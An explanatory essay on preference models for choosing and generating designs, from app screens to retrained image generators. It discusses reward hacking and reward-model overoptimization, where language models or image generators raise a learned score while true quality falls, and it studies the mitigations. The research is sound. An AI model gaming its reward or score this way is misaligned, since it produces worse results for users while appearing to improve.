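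Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the prior. Suppose the 16 posters are more alike than the software assumes, so that their utilities have a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. The software still halves the top score and predicts a utility of 0.99, but the top-scoring poster's expected utility is only 0.40.

The Gaussian process in the photo-editing tools shrinks its estimates towards the prior, which is why a photo that had won its only comparison got a mean of just 0.40. If all the model's assumptions were right, its predicted favourite would, on average, be as good as predicted. The assumptions are unlikely to be exactly right, so the favourite will probably still be somewhat worse than predicted on average.

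### What accuracy on pairs is worth

Developers often report a preference model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picks the design the person preferred. To see what this accuracy means for the final choice, let r be the correlation between score and utility. In the poster example, r is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Take two designs at random. If scores and utilities are jointly normal, the difference in score and the difference in utility also have a correlation of r. The model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

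accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.71, the accuracy is 75%. The best-scoring design has an expected utility of r times that of the real favourite, so the formula can also run backwards, from a measured accuracy (such as the one for app screens in the next section) to the quality of the choice:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation r | Utility of the best-scoring of 16 | Utility of the best-scoring of 1,000 |
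|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.08 |

A model with 80% accuracy and 16 designs does better than one with 60% accuracy and 1,000 designs, so better questions can help more than a larger search.

The conversion from accuracy to r can underestimate r, because people sometimes pick the design they like less, and a test counts the model as wrong when it disagrees with them. The conversion also requires accuracy measured on random pairs, because two of the best designs are harder to tell apart. Its most serious weakness is that it assumes joint normality, which may hold well enough among the ordinary designs on which developers measure accuracy but fail among the extreme designs that a search finds.

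### When searching further makes the design worse

The errors so far have been random, in the sense that a high score is always good news, just less good than it looks. A systematic error is different. Suppose a person compares posters with colour strengths between 0 and 1 and always prefers the stronger colours. The model concludes that the score should equal the colour strength x. But the person's utility is really

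u = x − x²/4

which rises up to x = 2 and then falls. Between 0 and 1 the model ranks every pair correctly. A generator that searches beyond this range finds a poster with x = 2, where the score is 2 and the utility is 1. At x = 4, the score has doubled and the utility is back to 0. At x = 5, the utility is −1.25, and the person would rather have the plainest poster they started with.

The person would have to compare some posters with much stronger colours. More answers about the original posters would not help, because the model already predicts all of them. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that doesn't improve the design, or makes it worse. Software that searches for higher scores can do this without any intention.

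Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models, using written answers to instructions in place of designs. Testing thousands of answers on people would have cost too much, so they treated a large preference model's scores as the true preferences. They used this model to label pairs of answers without noise, then trained smaller preference models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

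Their simplest search was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To compare searches of different sizes, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selection moves the results away from what the generator normally produces. An answer that scores above a fraction F of all answers becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely to appear. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers:

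K = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between the distribution of the highest-scoring of n designs and that of a single randomly drawn design is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0 for n = 1, about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each equal increase requires multiplying the number of candidates.

With d = √K, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − βd)

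The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes the damage, which grows faster. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 147 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on searches with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator to produce higher-scoring answers, a similar formula with log d in place of the last d fitted better.

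They also showed that normally distributed random error can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula a higher score always means a higher expected utility. They attribute most of the fall to the preference model failing on answers unlike its training data. For example, they suggest that longer answers may be better within the training data, but not without limit. This is the same mistake as with the colour strength above. The fall was smaller with larger preference models, and more comparisons gave better results.

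With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the preference models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Someone editing a photo will never answer that many questions. The photo-editing tools need far fewer because they search only a dozen sliders, whereas a large preference model for images has to rely mostly on other people's answers.

The experiment also defined the large model's scores as the truth, so a good result means only that this model scored the answer highly. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose something that merely appears to be what they want, which the experiment could not capture.

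### What later work has added

Some newer methods train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model whose errors it could exploit, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

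Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a search can usefully go with a given number of comparisons. They model the options as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, much like the posters above. If M is the number of comparisons and every option is relevant to the request, the gain over an average option is at most

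σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2M) ) )

The number of comparisons, M, limits the result because M comparisons can involve at most 2M options, so even someone who learned everything about those options could only pick the best of them. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% gain from 500 times as many comparisons. The formula also suggests that the number of candidates in a best-of-n search should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

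To test the theory, they trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. They then searched among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score reached during the search. For their smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M.

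The diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same model, and fit slightly better than the square root when the answers were noisy. The square root fit significantly better only for the larger models. The judge was again a model, not a person.

The theory also treats designs that nobody has compared as unrelated to the rest, whereas a Gaussian process assumes that similar designs have similar appeal. Where that assumption holds, a design tool can do better with a few answers than this limit suggests.

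In practice, the harder problem is knowing when to stop. In both experiments, the researchers could find the peak because they had the true score. A design tool has only its own predicted score, which usually keeps rising after the true score has peaked, so it has to ask the person about the new designs.

Gao and colleagues estimated that, in reinforcement learning, splitting a search of total length d into k equal stages and collecting new comparisons after each one raises the final true score by βd × log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, and the new comparisons remove none of the loss from random error. Still, the result supports asking a few questions in every round, as interactive tools do, even when the early answers already seem to point to a clear favourite.

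### Penalising uncertainty

A tool can also avoid designs that it knows little about. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each score:

adjusted score = mean − c × standard deviation

Suppose a golden photo has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a bluish photo has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With c = 1, the golden photo scores 0.2 and the bluish one 0.7, so the tool returns the bluish photo.

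Expected improvement rewards uncertainty instead, so it favours the golden photo. A tool can seek out uncertainty when it asks questions and avoid it when it makes the final choice, because a question about an uncertain design wastes at most a few seconds of the person's time, while a bad final choice leaves them with a photo they don't like.

Ben-Haim suggests a related rule that starts from the lowest utility the person would accept. The tool picks the design whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations before its real utility falls below that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the golden photo's estimate could be too high by 0.7 standard deviations and the bluish photo's by 1.7, so the tool picks the bluish photo. If the minimum is 1.1, only the golden photo is expected to reach it, so the tool picks that one. Since comparisons reveal only differences in utility, the minimum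 would have to be the utility of a design the person knows, such as the original photo.

If the model's means and uncertainties are right, the penalty lowers expected utility by 0.2 units, because the golden photo is better on average than the cautious choice. If the tool starts from other people's answers, people with unusual taste lose the most, because the tool is likely to be least sure about their real favourites. The penalty makes more sense when a bad result would have serious consequences, or when the model is likely to be wrong about unfamiliar designs.

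Large preference models usually don't provide a standard deviation, but developers can train several of them and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such ensembles and other cautious adjustments reduced the damage from over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

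The colour example shows one reason a penalty on disagreement between models can fail. If every model in the ensemble was trained on posters with colour strengths between 0 and 1, they may all predict that stronger colour is better. They would then give similarly high scores to the garish poster at x = 5, and the penalty would be close to zero. The same could happen with visible artefacts in generated images.

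### Letting the person pick from a shortlist

The tool can let the person choose from the few designs with the highest scores instead of giving them only the top one. In the example with 16 posters, the top-scoring poster had an expected utility of 1.25. If the person picks the better of the top two without error, the expected utility rises to about 1.5. With the top four, it is roughly 1.65, close to the real favourite's 1.77, so one extra question recovers most of the utility lost to the model's random errors.

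However, people also make mistakes when they choose from a shortlist. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how an imperfect assistant can narrow down the options for an imperfect person. In the opening example, Alice chooses between three routes. Alone, she picks the best route 90% of the time and the second-best the other 10%. If an assistant offers her only the best and the worst routes, she picks the best 100% of the time, because she never confuses those two.

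The assistant in this example ranks the routes differently from Alice, and this helps her. Song and colleagues worked out when such a difference helps by swapping two options in the assistant's ranking. A swap helps the person if both options are among those they value least, and harms them if one is their favourite. If only the favourite has any value to them, the ideal assistant puts it first and ranks the others in the reverse of the person's order, so that the shortlist contains no close rivals.

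This result is less useful for design tools than it sounds. Confusing two posters matters only if one is much better than the other, and people seldom confuse such pairs. In the theory too, reordering options near the top is harmful if their values are close, and most reordering is harmful if the person chooses very erratically.

The ideal assistant must also have identified the real favourite already. If a tool fills the shortlist with its predicted favourite and three poor designs, the person will reliably pick the predicted favourite, whether or not it is their real favourite. To guard against the model's errors, a shortlist needs several strong candidates, preferably quite different from each other. Different designs are easier to tell apart than near-copies, and their predicted scores are less likely to share the same error.

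Song and colleagues also studied shortlists that serve many people at once. They took about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, kept five kinds and simulated diners who made random mistakes when choosing from a fixed menu of three. Once the diners were accurate enough, further accuracy reduced the share who did better with the menu than with all five kinds. A shorter menu helps people who choose erratically by leaving fewer poor options, but it hurts people who know what they like if their favourite is missing. By the same logic, a shortlist based on a crowd's average taste would suit undecided users better than those with a firm and unusual preference.

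No real diners took part, and the theory assumes that the order of the options doesn't matter. Song and colleagues say this is almost certainly untrue in practice. A tool can shuffle the designs and hide their scores so that the person doesn't simply pick the one at the top.

A shortlist does little to protect against systematic error if every design on it comes from the top of the same ranking. With the colour model above, the person would be choosing between four garish posters. The tool could give one of the four places to a design the person has already picked over several others, and add a button for rejecting all four. If the person keeps choosing the older design, that suggests the search has gone too far.

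## Generated app screens chosen from eight comparisons

A language model can write the code for 16 versions of an app screen almost as easily as for one, but the person who asked needs only one and may not want to look through all 16 every time. A preference model could choose for them, but a newly generated screen has no list of settings to learn about, unlike the photos in Sequential Gallery, which had twelve sliders, or the laptop bags, which had nine optional features. Most people also won't answer hundreds of questions first. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Das and colleagues, 2026) tried to use only eight comparisons per person by also using the preferences of earlier users.

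### Interfaces built from a list of parts

The older system in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) did have a list of factors to work with. It built on SUPPLE, software that assembles control panels from standard parts such as sliders, checkboxes and drop-down lists. SUPPLE picks the arrangement with the lowest score, which is a weighted sum of more than forty factors. For instance, one factor records whether a slider is used, and another measures how much a picture has to shrink. Developers had been setting the weights by hand.

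Gajos and Weld's addition, ARNAULD, learns the weights from choices. It shows two versions of a control, such as a slider and a drop-down list for the brightness of a lamp, and asks which the person prefers. Sliders take up more room, so choosing them may force the rest of the panel into separate tabs. When that happens, ARNAULD also asks about the whole panel. The version the person prefers should have the lower cost. The software looks for weights that fit as many answers as possible, by as wide a margin as possible, so a few contradictory answers don't stop it.

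With a simulated user, ARNAULD's panels were nearly as good as the ideal ones after about 25 questions. The better of its two rules for choosing questions needed about the same number when 10% of the answers were wrong.

Four experienced programmers also tried it. Two of them, who had worked on SUPPLE, first set the weights by hand. One programmer's weights contradicted 26% of the choices they then made in ARNAULD, and the other's contradicted 22%. Two people are a tiny sample, but they knew SUPPLE well, so ordinary users would probably find it at least as hard to express their taste as numbers.

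Forty factors are enough to tell a slider from a drop-down list. They can't explain why one music player looks more polished than another.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs

Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate four phone screens for each of 100 descriptions. This gave six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty professional designers judged every pair, choosing one screen and rating it "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not report a tie. The task took each designer 90 to 120 minutes, or 9 to 12 seconds per pair.

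The 2026 paper calls this dataset new, but it is evidently the one *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) introduced. Both papers report 20 designers, the same 600 pairs and the same level of agreement. Both also describe a follow-up in which 13 of the designers wrote 1,378 explanations. The disagreement reported in the 2026 paper is therefore the same finding, not a replication.

On average, two of the designers picked the same screen in 62.4% of pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree in 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

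alpha = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25

Agreement was highest for forms (72%) and lowest for cameras, media players, login screens and pages of legal terms (54% to 57%).

The follow-up covered the 106 pairs on which the designers had split most evenly, by 11 to 9 or closer. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the designers' explanations into themes. Some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more content in view. They also disagreed about light and dark colours, decorative pictures, and whether to have one prominent button or show more of the app's functions. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices, because people in the card-trick experiments fluently explained choices they had never made.

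Disagreement between people doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Suppose all 20 designers had the same taste but picked the screen they preferred only 75% of the time. Two of them would then agree on a pair with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, almost exactly the agreement rate that Peng and colleagues found. With only one taste to learn, adapting the model to each person would be pointless.

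The designers kept 92.7% of their original choices in the follow-up. That figure may overstate their consistency, because each of them could see their earlier answer while explaining it, and keeping it was the easiest thing to do. Peng and colleagues also mention that some people switched when the same or a similar contested pair came up again. Measuring the noise properly would require repeating some pairs without showing the earlier answers.

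*DesignPref* has better evidence that tastes differ. Models trained on one designer's 360 answers predicted that designer's choices on new pairs 60.16% of the time, compared with 57.45% for a pooled model trained on all 20 designers' 7,200 answers. If the designers had differed only by random mistakes, the pooled model should have been more accurate, because the mistakes would average out. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste, though a gap of under three points doesn't show how much.

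### A new user as a mixture of earlier ones

A pooled model handles opposite tastes badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two replies about equally, which helps neither user. But a separate model for each person needs far more than eight comparisons.

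Recommendation systems, like the photo-editing tool Meta-PO, rely on earlier users who resemble the new one. *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering* (2012) explains that the software usually needs a fairly large number of answers to find these users, so it should choose its questions well. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) applies a related method to text written by a language model. The method describes each new user by a set of weights on shared scoring functions, and next asks about the pair it is most uncertain about. Peng and colleagues put the weights on earlier designers instead, so their software might treat a new user as 40% one designer, 25% another and so on.

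Suppose there are only two earlier designers, Ana and Ben. At the start, each has a weight of 0.5. The software shows the new user a crowded list and a sparse one. Ana had picked the crowded list, and Ben the sparse one. Suppose also that a new user gives the same answer as the designer they resemble 70% of the time (a number invented for this example). The new user picks the crowded list, and Bayes' rule gives

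weight of Ana = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

Ben's weight falls to 0.30. If a second answer also matches Ana's and not Ben's, her weight rises to 0.84. The real software adjusts the weights more gradually because it uses a temperature of 2, which in the usual definition takes the square root of the odds. Ana's weight after one answer would then be 0.60, so a careless click has less effect.

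The software chooses each question by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about the weights. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equal weights and 0.88 bits for weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Either answer to the question above would have led to a 0.70/0.30 split, so the question's expected gain was 0.12 bits. A question on which Ana and Ben had given the same answer would have an expected gain of zero, because the reply could not favour one over the other. The software therefore asks about pairs on which the earlier designers disagreed.

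Gajos and Weld had ruled out this way of choosing questions as intractable for their problem, where the weights on forty factors could take any value. Here there are only 20 earlier designers, four possible answers and 360 pairs to choose from, so a computer can check every question.

After the eight answers, the software has to judge screens that nobody has seen before. It converts each screenshot into a list of 512 numbers, using a modified version of UIClip, an existing model for assessing interface designs. For a new pair of screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs among the 360 and combines the earlier designers' answers to them:

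score = Σ_j w_j × Σ_d π_d × c_dj

w_j is the weight of the earlier pair j, which is larger when that pair is more similar to the new one, and π_d is the weight of designer d. c_dj is the designer's answer for pair j, which is 2 if they found the first screen "much better", 1 if "better", and −1 or −2 if they preferred the second. A positive score predicts that the new user will prefer the first screen.

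For instance, suppose Ana found the crowded screen better (1) in a single similar pair, and Ben found the sparse one much better (−2). With equal weights, the score is −0.5, which predicts the sparse screen. With weights of 0.70 for Ana and 0.30 for Ben, the score is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which predicts the crowded one. With the more cautious weights of 0.60 and 0.40, the score is −0.20, which still predicts the sparse screen.

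Ben has extra influence in this example because "much better" counts double. In the real data, one designer answered that strongly less than 1% of the time and another about 94% of the time. At equal weights, the second designer has nearly twice the influence of the first, perhaps only because they use stronger language.

The mixture also can't represent someone who disagrees with all the earlier designers. If all 20 preferred light backgrounds in every similar pair, the mixture would predict a light background whatever the weights. The eight questions wouldn't reveal the error, because there is no reason to ask about pairs on which the earlier designers agreed.

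### What the eight answers added

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions by treating each of the 20 designers in turn as the new user and the other 19 as earlier users. They gave the software the new user's answers to the eight chosen questions, then had it predict that person's choices on 120 pairs it had not used. The table shows the results beside those from *DesignPref*, but the models differ and the test pairs may too.

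| Model | Answers used from the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *DesignPref*, all designers pooled | 360, among 7,200 | 57.45% |
| *DesignPref*, one model per designer | 360 | 60.16% |
| Mixture of earlier designers | 0 | 61.12% |
| Mixture of earlier designers | 8 | 62.05% |

The eight answers raised accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction out of 120. Without any answers from the new user, the model already had 92% of its final lead over guessing and did better than the individual models in *DesignPref* did with 360 personal answers. Its success therefore comes mostly from using the earlier designers' answers well, with the new user's answers adding very little.

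Peng and colleagues call the improvement modest. They also gave a person's earlier choices to GPT-5.2, a much larger general model. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2 was right 59.1% of the time without those choices and did worse with them.

The choice of one other designer, picked at random from the group, would predict a person's choice on a pair 62.4% of the time, slightly more often than the model does. The other designer has the advantage of seeing the screens, and this figure covers all 600 pairs. Still, the model could improve a lot on app screens before reaching the limit of what shared taste can predict. Knowing the majority's choice on every pair would predict an individual's choices between 62% and 75% of the time. The rate would be 62% if the designers were either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and 75% if they split three to one on every pair.

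The previous section's formula converts an accuracy of 62.05% into a correlation of about 0.37 between the model's score and the person's utility. The model's top pick from 16 screens should therefore have an average utility about 0.65 standard deviations above the mean (0.37 × 1.77), compared with 1.77 for the person's own favourite. That makes the pick about as good as the person's fourth or fifth choice, and clearly better than a random screen. Without any answers from the person, the pick would average 0.60, so the eight answers add about 0.05.

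Besides joint normality, this conversion assumes that the 16 screens are independent draws and that the model is as accurate on them as on the test pairs. If people picked the screen they liked less in 10% of comparisons, the model's real accuracy would be about 65% and its pick would average 0.80, which is still far from the favourite.

### Twelve designers and 20 new screens

Peng and colleagues then used the model to choose screens for 12 new designers. Each participant described the kinds of interface they usually liked, in a median of 28 words, and answered eight comparisons. GPT-5.2 then generated screens for 20 new descriptions. Participants compared the results of four methods in pairs and could not declare a tie. The last two methods in the table chose from the same 16 screens.

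| How the screen was made and chosen | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Generated without information about the person | 41.25% |
| Generated using the written profile | 47.5% |
| Same, then GPT-5.2 chose from 16 using the profile | 50.9% |
| Same, then the preference model chose from 16 | 60.35% |

Each figure combines comparisons with all three other methods, so it does not show how often the preference model beat GPT-5.2 directly. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the four figures gives an estimate of about 57%, assuming participants compared each pair of methods about equally often.

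An advantage of this size is hard to establish with 12 people and 20 descriptions. The preference model beat GPT-5.2 on 12 of the 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Peng and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their participants, and the preference model ranked first overall in 96.8% of them. This is more convincing, but it only tests whether the ranking would hold with different people, not with different screens. The preference model is probably the better of the two selectors, but its advantage could be quite small.

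The two selectors picked the same screen in 23 of 240 cases. Two random selectors would agree in 15. Weak predictors rarely agree even when both are useful, so this small overlap doesn't show that one of them was choosing almost at random. Under the same normal assumptions as before, two selectors that each had a correlation of 0.37 with the person's taste, and made unrelated errors, would also agree about 23 times.

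### Written profiles against comparisons

Peng and colleagues conclude that comparisons capture trade-offs that people leave out of a written description. Their participants' answers give this some support. Designers who said they liked expressive screens still rejected ones with weak contrast, and some who said they liked minimal screens chose a crowded one when the extra information made browsing easier. The two SUPPLE developers, whose weights contradicted their choices, had similar difficulty stating their preferences in advance.

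However, the online test was a weak test of the written profile. GPT-5.2 was instructed to discard faulty screens first, then prefer those with better overall design, and consult the profile only when several screens were about equally strong, so it was mostly judging general quality. The profile had also already shaped all 16 screens, so both selectors got part of its benefit. A fairer test would have GPT-5.2 put the profile first, or have participants provide more than a few lines.

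Besides the eight answers, the preference model had the advantage of thousands of earlier judgements of generated screens, none of which were in GPT-5.2's instructions. The test therefore compared two whole systems, which differed in far more than whether the person wrote a description or made choices.

People's explanations can also reveal preferences that their choices don't show. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied how people want an interface to ask them for input. Its three participants agreed with the profiles that software had learned from their behaviour, but their explanations revealed further preferences. They also wanted to adjust the profile themselves with sliders. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues similarly object, in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, that ratings and rankings leave out the reasons designers give when they criticise a screen.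 Someone who needs large text could say so in a short description, whereas eight comparisons of crowded and sparse layouts might never reveal it.

### The crowd's choice, and the person's own

Peng and colleagues attribute most of the online improvement to the eight answers. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no participant saw the screen that the preference model would have chosen without those answers. The offline results suggest that the model would have done nearly as well without them. The twelve participants may have preferred the model's screens mainly because it had learned what designers generally like.

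Testing this would take at most 20 more questions per participant. The software already starts with equal weights on all the earlier designers, so it could make one choice with those weights and another with the personal ones, then ask participants which they prefer. If they chose the personal version only about half the time, a developer could drop the eight questions.

The participants were designers, like the people whose preferences the model used. Someone with poor eyesight, or a taste that no designer shares, might benefit less from the same mixture. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they need a larger and more varied group, and that they don't know how many comparisons ordinary users would put up with.

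The model can also choose only among the screens the generator produces. If all 16 are too crowded for someone, the best-scoring one will be too. *AlignUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) uses earlier users' preferences to guide the generation itself, which could avoid this problem but would also give the generator more chances to produce screens that the model overrates.

Nobody in the study looked through all 16 screens and picked a favourite, so the win rates don't show how often the model found a person's real favourite. With a correlation of 0.37, it would find the favourite about one time in six, compared with one time in sixteen for a random pick.

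Under the same assumptions, a shortlist would help even more here than with the previous section's posters. If the person always picked their favourite from the model's four best-scoring screens, their choice would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.65 for the model's own pick and 1.03 for the person's favourite of four random screens. Looking at four screens takes a few seconds, and that one choice would add about 15 times as much as the eight answers did.

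## Image generators trained to raise a preference score

In the app-screen study, the preference model chose among finished screens and left the generator unchanged. Developers of image generators also use preference models to retrain the generator, so that its later images tend to score higher. Hundreds of small adjustments can take the output much further from the generator's usual images than a choice among 16 candidates can, so errors in the preference model can do more damage.

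### A score learned from a crowd

HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are two common preference models for images. Both build on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their developers trained CLIP further on large collections of people's choices between images. Most of the experiments below used HPSv2, the second version of HPS.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, describe the usual training. For each vote, the model gives a score r_w to the image that won and r_l to the one that lost. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted probability, and the training loss is

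loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) )

If the winner's score is higher by 1, the model's predicted probability of that vote is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the winner's score is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the votes. The model's inputs are the image and the prompt, so it can score images that nobody has voted on.

The formula contains nothing about who voted, so it averages opposite tastes, as the pooled models in the previous section did.

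Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested several preference models on four collections of human choices. On average, PickScore predicted 69% of the choices, HPSv2 70% and the newer HPSv3 75%. HPSv2's accuracy ranged from 65% on one collection to 83% on another, so a single figure is a poor guide to how well it will do on a different kind of picture.

### From choosing images to changing the generator

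Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the generator's weights. In a common method called GRPO, each step goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt.
2. The preference model scores each image.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the generator so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

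Each training step starts from the generator as the previous step left it, so small changes build up. Suppose the preference model greatly overrates garish images, and the generator produces one in every 10,000. Picking the best-scoring of 16 images can raise that rate at most 16-fold, to one in 625. If each training step instead raised the odds of a garish image by 5% (an invented figure), garish images would make up about a fifth of the output after 160 steps and 95% after 250.

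Retraining can also leave a person without good alternatives. Someone who dislikes the highest-scoring of 16 images from the original generator can look at the other 15, but after retraining all 16 may be garish.

### Janus-Pro under four kinds of reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, retrained Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, in four runs of about 3,000 steps, each with a different reward. The first run used HPS. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. The third used ORM, a model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. The researchers tracked several other scores throughout.

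Training on a single score mostly raised that score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score, a separate measure of visual appeal, but the images matched their prompts less well and had vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. The measurements for this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced images that matched their prompts better but scored lower for appeal. These images tended to be plain, similar scenes built around a central object.

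Distorted objects appeared under every reward, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing scores penalise such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from a single prompt. Human judges had marked one image in each pair as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. The table shows how often each score was higher for the clean image, with ties counting as half.

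| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% can't be distinguished from chance. The Aesthetic Score was below 50% by more than chance would easily explain, so training on it could make flawed images more common. Grounding DINO tied on most pairs, probably because it still detects a bent racket as a racket.

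The pairs record which image had a flaw, and people may sometimes prefer the flawed image for its colours or composition. So HPS may not be wrong about people's preferences in all 94 cases. But if a score doesn't penalise duplicated limbs, training a generator to raise that score won't teach it to avoid them.

It is less clear that the training caused the distortions. Hong and colleagues also built their own artefact detector, and its scores did not improve meaningfully during any of the four runs. This shows that the training failed to remove distortions, but the generator may have been making them before the training began.

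Another result complicates the claim that HPS training makes images less realistic. That effect should lower scores on WISE, a benchmark that includes a score for realism. The WISE score did fall for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, from 0.55 to 0.47, but it rose for the 1-billion-parameter version, from 0.36 to 0.45.

The realism score for each image comes from GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rather than from people. The other scores missed some of the distortions, and GPT-4o may have too. Alternatively, the smaller generator may have been so poor at first that HPS training made its images more realistic overall, despite the garish colours. The larger generator had less room to improve, so the harm could have outweighed the benefit. The second explanation fits both results, but only human judgements of the same images could show whether it is correct.

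### Other scores produce other drifts

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, failed faster. When they trained it on HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, which uses a larger model that can interpret images and text, made the images unnaturally dark instead.

The HPSv2-trained generator scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, but its score on UniGenBench, the researchers' own test of how well images follow their prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Checking a second preference score would not have revealed this decline.

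Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their own preference model, which scores images in the compressed form the generator works with. At first, their model's score and PickScore rose together, but later PickScore levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it drifted toward anime when the prompt didn't ask for a photographic style. They noticed that their preference model tended to give higher scores to images with people.

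Kao and colleagues also found that an image generator added a person after 500 steps of training on HPSv3. The prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a drift toward photorealism, along with garbled, unrequested text. One generator moved toward anime and another toward photographs, though both were trained on scores learned from human choices. These directions probably reflect the particular votes and models more than any general taste. Many voters may well have liked the pictures with people in them, but that doesn't mean they want a person in every picture.

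### Limits, detectors and win rates

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the generator can move. The software can subtract a penalty from the average score, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new generator and the original. If training reached the best possible balance, each image's original probability would be multiplied by

e^(score / β)

and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

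Suppose one in 1,000 images is flawed before training, and the preference model scores flawed images 1 point higher than ordinary ones. With β = 1, training raises the flawed share to about one in 370. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%. A strong penalty (large β) keeps flawed images rare, but it also limits real improvements, because the formula gives a point the same weight whether or not the image deserves it.

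Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and a cap on the size of each update stabilised training and delayed the unwanted drifts. Wang and colleagues describe a training objective that includes both, but the images still collapsed when HPSv2 was the reward.

Combining scores helps when one score penalises what the other overrates. When HPSv2 was combined with CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its text, FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score rose to 61.8, slightly above the original generator's, but some over-saturation remained. Janus-Pro also produced over-saturated and distorted images with HPS and Grounding DINO combined. As with the ensembles discussed earlier, adding scores together doesn't help with a flaw that none of them penalises.

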